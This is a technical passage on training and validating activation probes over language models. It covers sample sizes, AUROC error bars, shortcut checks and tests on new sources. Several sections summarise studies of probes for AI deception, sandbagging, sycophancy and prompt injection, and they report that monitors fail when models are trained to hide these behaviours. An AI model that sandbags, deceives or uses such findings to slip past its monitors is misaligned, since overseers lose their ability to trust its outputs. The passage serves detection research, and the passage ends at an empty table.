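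The label and test set together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in log m, while the language model being probed, the writer and the prompt together explained less than 10%. Among the instruction tests alone, however, the choice of writer mattered about as much as the choice of test set. Many of the individual estimates of m are rough, with 95% intervals spanning more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves that rose at all.

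### Coverage of the kinds of text

The instruction label had six test sets, each with a different kind of failure, such as the assistant refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or repeating its answer to an earlier question. The four high-stakes test sets look just as varied, with chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and requests to software tools.

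Checkervarty tested whether examples of one kind help a probe classify the other kinds. It trained three probes for each test set: one on examples of the same kind as the test set, one on the whole mixture, and one on the mixture without that kind. The table gives medians for generated conversations first, then for real ones. These curves start from as few as two examples, so the half-gain sizes differ from those above.

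| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the own kind | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

When a probe is trained only on the kind of example it will be tested on, the three labels need similar numbers of examples. The numbers differ when the training set mixes several kinds. For the high-stakes label, training on a conversation about surgery also helps the probe with tornado warnings, so nearly every example in the mixture is useful. For the instruction label, a probe trained on real examples of needless refusals was close to chance on all the other kinds of failure, presumably because it had learnt to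 recognise refusals. If only one example in six is useful for a given test, the builder needs six times as many examples.

With generated conversations, instruction probes needed about ten times as many mixed examples as probes for the other two labels, but only 1.6 times as many examples of their own kind. Poor coverage accounts for the remaining factor of six, which is 79% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. With real conversations, it accounts for 66%. The instruction label has six kinds of example instead of four, which could explain a factor of 1.5 at most.

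However, the title's "not difficulty" is too strong for individual kinds, because the half-gain size on a test's own kind ranged from about 5 examples for clinical documents to 44 for replies based on an outdated document. Differences in difficulty mostly average out in comparisons of whole labels, and there were only three labels.

Adding more examples also doesn't make up for choosing them badly. With the general prompt, the AUROC of instruction probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's conversations fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. Describing the test conversations in the prompt raised the AUROC at 590 examples by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four models that wrote training conversations. Instruction probes also improved when language models were used to find inputs the probe misclassified and it was retrained on them, but they never did better than with the best training set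 from an ordinary prompt. Filtering out conversations that were easy to classify by their vocabulary made no difference.

### Planning the labelling

Checkervarty turns the coverage result into a test that needs no real traffic:

1. List the K kinds of text that the label covers.
2. Generate examples of both classes for each kind, and keep track of which kind each example belongs to.
3. Train a probe on one kind and measure its AUROC on the others. Repeat for every kind and take the median, T.
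4. Estimate how many times more mixed examples than own-kind examples the probe needs with R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and R is 1. If they have nothing in common, T is 0.5 and R equals K.

Suppose the clinic lists five kinds of urgent message: injuries, infections, poisonings, heart problems and mental health crises. It finds T = 0.85, so R = 1 + 2 × 4 × 0.15 = 2.2. The typical half-gain size for a single kind was 7 to 17 messages, and multiplying by R gives 15 to 37 for the mixture. If the curve has k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many, or roughly 140 to 340 messages, half of them urgent.

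This is a rough guide. R was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones. Generated kinds of message tend to resemble each other more than real kinds do, so T comes out too high and the budget too low. For the instruction label, the estimate from generated texts was 3.0 and the measured median was 6.3. A clinic that has even a few dozen real messages of each kind should measure T on those.

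Real messages are also the best addition to a generated training set. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, 32 labelled examples from the target source raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94.

For some labels, the gains continue far beyond these numbers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for sabotage and deception in three very large models, trained on equal shares of 28 families of examples. Increasing the training set from 39,000 rows to 153,000 raised AUROC in all 12 comparisons, and the gain was statistically significant in nine. The smaller sets already included about 1,400 rows from every family, so the improvement came from more examples of the same kinds. A developer who needs to prevent a few very damaging failures may find the extra examples worth paying for.

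### How uncertain a small test is

Positives are needed for testing as well as for training. Suppose the clinic tests its probe on 10 urgent and 1,000 routine messages and gets an AUROC of 0.9. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* gives an approximate formula for the standard error of an AUROC of A:

SE² = [A²(1 − A)/(1 + A)] / n₁ + [A(1 − A)²/(2 − A)] / n₀

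With these numbers, the first term is 0.0426/10 = 0.00426 and the second is 0.0082/1,000 = 0.000008. The standard error is 0.065, and almost all of it comes from the ten urgent messages, so another 100,000 routine messages would not noticeably reduce it.

Adding and subtracting two standard errors gives a range of 0.77 to 1.03, which is impossible because AUROC can't exceed 1. The remedy is to work with the log-odds:

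1. The log-odds of 0.9 are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.
2. The standard error on this scale is 0.065 / (0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73.
3. Two standard errors either side give 0.75 to 3.65.
4. Converting back with the sigmoid function gives an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.97.

The probe could be mediocre or excellent. With 100 urgent messages, the interval would be 0.85 to 0.93.

The log-odds step improves intervals from small samples. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated 10,000 small studies in each of several settings. With 20 cases of each class and a true AUROC of 0.9, three common 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. An interval based on log-odds did well in that setting, and was only slightly too narrow when one class was nine times as large as the other.

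Recall has the same problem. If the probe catches all ten urgent messages, the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that perfect recall is certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. When the probe catches ten out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for recall is 72% to 100%.

A test with ten positives is also weak evidence of whether a change to the training data helped. Tyagi and Heimersheim found a gain of 0.05 from extra negatives, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.065. Scoring both probes on the same messages cancels some of the noise, but Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure the gain only because they had many more labelled positives for testing than they used for training.

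If the clinic has 60 urgent messages in total, training on 30 and testing on 30 would give an interval of 0.80–0.95 around an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.68–0.97 if it trained on 50 and tested on 10. After testing, the clinic can refit the probe on all 60.

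## Checking what the probe has learnt

A test on messages from the same source as the training data couldn't reveal that the clinic's urgency probe had learnt to tell transcribed speech from typed text. Length, punctuation or the office that received a message can mislead a probe in the same way. A probe can also memorise which words went with which label, or reproduce errors in its training labels. The easiest way to look for such problems doesn't require a language model.

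### A classifier that sees only the text

The builder trains an ordinary text classifier on the same texts and labels as the probe, and scores it on the same test set. One version can use word counts, and another can use simple features such as length, the number of question marks and the last character. If either does as well as the probe, surface features are enough to predict the labels in this dataset, and the probe's test score can't show whether it uses anything deeper.

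*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for probes that predict whether a model's answer to a hard maths problem is correct. It uses 144,000 written solutions from each of two Qwen3 models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. The text classifiers use eleven measurements of the written reasoning, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were. The table shows AUROC on problems that were new to every classifier.

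| Classifier | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Eleven text features, boosted decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |

The probe was a small transformer with about 16 million parameters, so a linear probe might have done worse. Before the evaluation, Subhnil and colleagues decided to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best text classifier by 0.05. The probe missed that margin for both models. It would have met the margin for both against logistic regression on the same eleven features, so a weak baseline can change the conclusion.

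The probe picked up information that the eleven features miss, since adding its score to them raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. The combination did about as well as the probe alone, which suggests that the features contain little information the probe lacks. Subhnil and colleagues also removed the part of the probe's score that they could predict from five variables, such as the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the problem. AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72, so the probe kept almost three quarters of its advantage over chance.

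On a harder task, a much simpler baseline did slightly better than the probe. Some wrong solutions stay recoverable until one particular step, after which the model almost never reaches the right answer. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find that step and compared it with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. The rule came within two steps of the right place 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the probe, and did better in all ten training runs. Without this comparison, the probe's 46% might have looked like a success, although the labels were estimated from a few sampled continuations and may be too noisy for any probe to do much better.

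A text baseline has to be simple for a comparison with the probe to be informative. The language model computes its hidden states from the text, so a strong enough text classifier could in principle match any probe.

### Removing the textual evidence

Researchers who build probes to monitor a model's behaviour often produce examples of bad behaviour by asking the model for it, so the request is part of the text the model reads. A probe for deception may be able to classify these examples just by detecting the instruction to deceive.

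*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at ICML 2026, tested how well probes detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On those models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

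Anyone who relied on the 0.89 would have had a useless sandbagging monitor. But the drop may have more than one cause. Training a model to hide a behaviour changes its weights, so its hidden states may represent the behaviour differently or more weakly than the original model's.

Excluding tokens from pooling doesn't fully remove their information, because attention has already copied some of it into later tokens. One test set in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. Both versions have the same question and answer, but the background in the deceptive version's system prompt makes the answer a lie. The probes read only the answer's tokens, so any difference they detect between the versions must have come from the system prompt through attention. That difference could be a representation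 of lying or just a trace of what the system prompt described. Telling these apart requires system prompts that resemble the deceptive ones but don't make the answer false.

### Control tasks

Researchers use a text baseline to look for shortcuts in the data, and a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for probes that read hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, and label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb.

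The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition and "ran" as a plural noun in every sentence. The tags follow no rule of language, so the probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows accuracy in percent.

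| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags and almost 22 points better on random ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the probe could have achieved much of that accuracy by memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't help.

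Selectivity and accuracy also ranked the layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

### Does a probe need to be selective?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that this penalises good probes. They treat probing as a way of measuring how much information a hidden state R gives about a label T:

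I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average cross-entropy)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information the hidden state carries about the label. A probe's cross-entropy on new data can't on average be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on that information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding the information. It is also unclear why a probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language includes knowing a lot of words.

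Their own control replaces each hidden state with a fixed vector for the word, which ignores the rest of the sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty of 3.61 bits fell to 0.23 with a probe on the language model BERT and to 0.39 with a probe on the fixed word vectors. BERT's hidden states therefore seem to identify the part of speech almost completely, but the word alone does nearly as well. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did no better than the word vectors. This control serves the same purpose as a text-only baseline, and Belinkov reports that later work found it almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control, both in theory and in practice.

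Low selectivity can be misleading in other ways. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that reads properties out of a language model with prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison by this measure, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Random tags depend on word identity, which the language model represents, so a high score on them doesn't come only from what the probe has learnt.

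Pimentel and colleagues were arguing about measurement, but their point about memorising applies even more to a filter. If the clinic's probe has memorised that "sepsis" and "unconscious" go with urgent messages, it has learnt something useful. The clinic should care whether the probe works on new messages, and a probe with low selectivity can still do that.

High selectivity doesn't guarantee that a probe has learnt the target property either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the probe succeeds because the hidden states encode the property. But the clinic's speech detector had learnt the wrong thing, and its selectivity was still nearly the highest possible. Its AUROC was 0.99 with the original labels and would have been about 0.5 with shuffled ones.

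### Control tasks for whole texts

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit labels for single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The same word appears many times, so a probe can memorise its random tag in training and use it in testing. A message usually appears only once, so if each message has a random label, even a very large MLP should score about 0.5 on new messages. Mishra and colleagues' linear probes scored about 0.5 in this test. A higher score suggests a mistake, such as copies of the same message in both the training and test sets.

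The control is informative only if the random labels follow something that texts share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design such a control. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position.

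The paper uses two controls. The first gives all states at one position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

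The clinic could use the second control to check for its offices. Suppose that it has two offices with equal numbers of messages, and that 80% of messages from the first are urgent and 20% from the second. A probe that recognises only the office ranks a random urgent message above a random routine one in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

0.64 + 0.32 / 2 = 0.80

Shuffling the labels within each office leaves this shortcut intact, so the control probe should score about 0.80. If the real probe scores 0.90, it is 0.40 above random guessing but only 0.10 above the control. The clinic can also calculate the AUROC separately for each office, so that knowing the office doesn't help.

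### Three faults in the data

The two checks described so far work best when the builder already suspects a particular shortcut. Reading the data can reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. Two research teams found such shortcuts while studying sparse autoencoder features, whose meanings are often easier to guess than those of a probe's weights.

To train probes to recognise harmful requests, Smith and colleagues took harmful examples from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that every harmful one was an instruction, while the harmless set also contained questions. A probe trained on this data could have learnt to classify questions as harmless. The team also found other differences in formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed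 them before training the probes they reported.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar problem in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space, and the probes read the last token, where this difference appeared. Trimming every text to end in the same way would have removed this clue.

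In the third case, the problem was the labels. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that when their classifiers scored a sentence labelled grammatical as ungrammatical, the sentence often did look ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with CoLA's label on 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement. Language models make mistakes, so 25% may be too high, but even 13% disagreement changes how one should interpret a test score.

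Suppose that 13% of test labels are wrong at random, and that a probe is right about 90% of sentences. It will agree with the labels when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.87 + 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.796

The probe would appear 80% accurate. Another probe that reproduced the labels perfectly, including their mistakes, would appear 100% accurate but would be right only 87% of the time. Anyone choosing between the two by test accuracy would pick the worse one.

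Sparse autoencoders aren't essential for finding such faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The same kind of probe also picked out the mislabelled CoLA sentences. Smith and colleagues were less sure that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. A builder can do three things with any probe:

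- Read the 50 negatives with the highest scores and the 50 positives with the lowest. Wrong labels tend to collect there.
- Run the probe over a large amount of ordinary text and look at the tokens that score highest.
- Compare the two classes on length, first and last characters, punctuation and source before training anything.

### Changing only the property

A more demanding check is to change only the property that the label names. The clinic might write pairs of messages such as "My baby's temperature is 37.0" and "My baby's temperature is 40.5", and count how often the urgent version scores higher. It should also change the style while keeping the urgency the same, for example by typing out a phone call as a short note. The score should then barely change.

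This kind of test started a long dispute about whether language models represent truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to recognise true statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested these networks on negated statements and found that they failed. Marks and Tegmark concluded that such probes "may be identifying not truth, but other features that correlate with truth".

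In a more hopeful reply in 2024, Marks and Tegmark used simple, unambiguous statements and found linear directions that carried over to other topics and sentence structures. Shifting hidden states along these directions changed the model's judgements of whether a statement was true. The same year, Bürger and colleagues proposed two directions to explain the trouble with negation. One follows truth in every sentence, while the other follows it in affirmative sentences and reverses in negated ones.

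In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount this history and add that the answer depends on the layer. They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds.

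An AUROC of 0 takes as much information as an AUROC of 1. A probe that checked only whether the city and the country belong together would produce exactly this result:

| Statement | True? | Do city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |

Matching and truth are the same label in the first two rows and opposite labels in the last two. No test that uses only affirmative statements can distinguish them, and a layer sweep scored on such statements could easily select layer 7.

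Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. The pair of directions therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing, and the early dispute may have arisen partly because the teams read different layers.

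Poulis and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which truth probes transferred well to simple logical variations of their training statements but less well to broad sets of exam and trivia questions. In their own experiments, Poulis and colleagues found that probes did worse when judging a statement took several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany. Asking the model to assess whether the statement was correct changed the probes' directions and could help them transfer between factual tasks.

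Builders can also put this kind of contrast into the training data. The sycophancy data in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* pairs users' claims with replies, and a reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. In 29% of the negatives, the user is right and the model agrees honestly, so a probe that detects only agreement gets those wrong. It would still have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86, because most negatives are disagreements. The AUROC on honest and sycophantic agreements alone would be more informative, since an agreement detector would score 0.5 there.

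### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can pass all these checks and still find information that the language model doesn't use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where one property never varied, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' hidden states.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see how the model's predictions change. The results that Belinkov reviews are mixed. One team used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences designed to test this. Another team removed grammatical information by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing a property that probes could read well didn't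 necessarily change the model's predictions much.

The best direction for detecting a property may also differ from the best one for changing the model's behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better for steering. For sycophancy, it was the other way round.

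This distinction matters when a probe is supposed to predict the model's own behaviour, but not for a filter like the clinic's. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one without flagging the change. Linear probes detected the wrong result with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. But among the problems with a planted error, the probes' scores were nearly useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

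Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they trained the probes to detect planted errors, not to predict failures. When a probe gives nearly every planted error a very high score, the small remaining differences between scores may be mostly noise. A probe trained directly on final answers might have found a signal in the same hidden states.

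They also tried using the probes to correct the models' answers during generation. Telling a model to recheck whenever the probe flagged a problem made about as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score worked better. With Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed four wrong answers and made no correct ones wrong.

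## Testing on text from new sources and on updated models

The clinic's probe will eventually have to classify messages from a source that wasn't in its training data. The clinic may also compress, retrain or replace the language model that supplies the hidden states. Either change can ruin a probe that scored almost perfectly on its original test, but a builder can measure much of the damage before relying on the probe.

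### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Ordinary cross-validation mixes the texts from all datasets before splitting them, so every test part contains texts from datasets the probe has trained on. Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps each dataset whole:

1. Collect labelled datasets from several unrelated sources.
2. Set one dataset aside and fit the probe on the others, including the standardisation and the choice of C.
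3. Score the missing dataset.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.
5. Report the result for each dataset as well as the overall result.

AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class, because the dataset contains no pairs of a positive and a negative text. The builder can instead report recall if the texts are all positive, or the false positive rate if they are all negative. Another option is to pool the scores from all rounds and calculate a single AUROC. Pooling compares scores from different probes, so a general difference in scores between rounds also distorts the result.

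Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to linear probes that detect malicious prompts. The paper uses 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this test, which left 17. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. The harmless prompts include ordinary instructions and emails from Enron. The table shows AUROC for probes on four language models.

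| Language model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in cross-validation and 8.8% on unseen datasets, about 22 times the rate. Its AUROC was 0.997 on the official test splits of six datasets, so these splits revealed the drop on unseen datasets no better than cross-validation did. For Qwen-3.5-2B, the two AUROCs in the table differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the gap Fomin reports.

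### What recognising the source is worth

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. In cross-validation, a probe can classify text from these eleven datasets correctly just by identifying which dataset it came from.

Fomin's dataset sizes can be used to calculate how well a classifier would do if it ignored what a prompt asks for and scored it by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset. Every Enron email would score 0, every password attack would score 1, and every prompt from a dataset that is 40% malicious would score 0.4. Across the whole collection, this classifier would be right about 90% of prompts at a threshold of 0.5, and its AUROC would be 0.97. Because it could do this well and still have no basis for scoring prompts from a new dataset, a cross-validated AUROC of 0.996 is much less impressive than it looks.

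The average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets with substantial numbers of both classes, so single-class datasets are only part of the problem. The malicious prompts in such a dataset may share a template or style that the harmless ones lack, and a probe can learn that difference too. The next table shows accuracy in percent for the Llama-3.1-8B probe on the six datasets with official test splits. All except Mosscap and Enron contain both classes.

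| Dataset | Held-out prompts from the same dataset | Whole dataset unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 |

Same-source accuracy was a poor predictor of which datasets the probes would do badly on. Results differed even between datasets with similar subject matter. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but when Fomin left each one out of training, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. Results also varied by language model, with probes catching 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool output, on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them on Qwen-3.5-2B.

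The choice of threshold explains part of this, since all these figures use 0.5 and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. But the probe also ranked examples poorly on some datasets. On BIPIA, where attackers hide instructions in emails, code and tables, its AUROC was only 0.655, so no threshold would have separated the two classes well.

An MLP probe with 512 hidden units did worse than logistic regression on unseen datasets, with a pooled AUROC of 0.841 compared with 0.912. Middle layers, the usual default, also did badly here. Average accuracy was about 72% at the 20th of the 32 layers and 82% at both the last layer and the fifth from last. Most of that difference came from BIPIA.

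### Finding and removing dependence on the source

Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on the hidden states used by the probe and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A probe could therefore use information about the source dataset to classify text, but this result doesn't show that it does.

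Fomin then looked for features whose weight depends on a particular dataset. If wⱼ is a feature's weight in the full probe and wⱼ(−i) is its weight when dataset i is missing, its retention is

rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of wⱼ(−i) / wⱼ

Suppose the clinic trains the probe on messages from its phone line, web form and app, and the probe has one feature for filler words such as "um" and another for chest pain.

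| Feature | Full weight | Without phone line | Without web form | Without app | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler words | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1 |
| Chest pain | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 |

The filler-word feature loses nearly all its weight without the phone-line data, so its link with urgency comes from that one dataset. Fomin counts a feature as dependent on the dataset if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were dependent in Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 in Gemma-3-27B. The Llama result depends heavily on the cut-off, with the share rising from 14% at 0.3 to 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7.

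A feature can have low retention without doing harm, because two features that carry the same information can exchange weight when the training data changes. When Fomin removed all 14 features from the Llama probe, average AUROC on unseen datasets that contain both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried came close to closing it:

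| Remedy | Change on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
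| Remove the 22 dataset-dependent features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The failure of the second remedy is the most informative. Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Information about the source and information about attacks therefore seem to share some directions, so deleting one will damage the other.

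Related training data helped more than any of these methods. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. A builder who expects text from a new source should therefore try to get some labelled examples from it, even if only a few dozen.

The same result shows that leave-one-dataset-out testing can also overestimate how well a probe handles new sources, because the probe may have trained on a dataset similar to the one left out. About a tenth of Fomin's prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset. The test also covers only the variation in the collection, so if every dataset contains only short prompts, it can't reveal the dilution that long ones cause. Inputs written to deceive a classifier are a separate and harder test.

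### Deception probes

Researchers have few natural examples of deception by language models on which to train probes, so they largely have to rely on transfer from other data. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used very simple artificial data to train linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect strategic deception.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply after either prompt. The probe doesn't read the statement's last five tokens, so the text it reads stops at a point like "The blue whale is the", where the model could still tell the truth or lie. The researchers train a logistic regression to predict from the remaining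 tokens which system prompt came before them. To score a real response, the probe averages over the response's tokens.

The probe worked surprisingly well on text from new sources, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. But it also flagged some completely honest responses, and researchers later found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

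The probe's reported recall has held up less well. The original team reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%, with the threshold set on ordinary, harmless responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, although the probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens. When they set the threshold on response averages instead, the ranking of responses stayed the same, but recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73%.

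#### Ten kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the smaller Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374, worse than guessing, on one part of the honesty benchmark MASK. Probes trained and tested within a single dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so testing only on text from the training source would not have revealed the poor results on other datasets.

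The team trained 2,000 probes with different system prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of system prompts explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, and each of the other three explained less than 3%. They take this to mean that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But the system prompt is the only difference between the two classes in training, so it determines what the probe learns, whether that is an intention to deceive or something else. A probe that had learnt to detect role-play would depend on the prompts just as much, and would also flag fiction.

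Better prompts improved the probes somewhat. The team wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The single probe that did best on a small validation set had a mean AUROC of 0.721 across the ten datasets. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but the team used the test results to make that choice. When they instead chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. The advantage of specialised probes therefore seems partly real, although even the best of them scored only 0.697 on the part of MASK where the original probe fell below chance.

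#### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy in one model

The October 2026 study *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* followed Apollo's method on Llama-3.1-8B and also trained probes for two other behaviours. For each test, the table gives the highest AUROC among five probes.

| Behaviour | New source | Same-source AUROC | New-source AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
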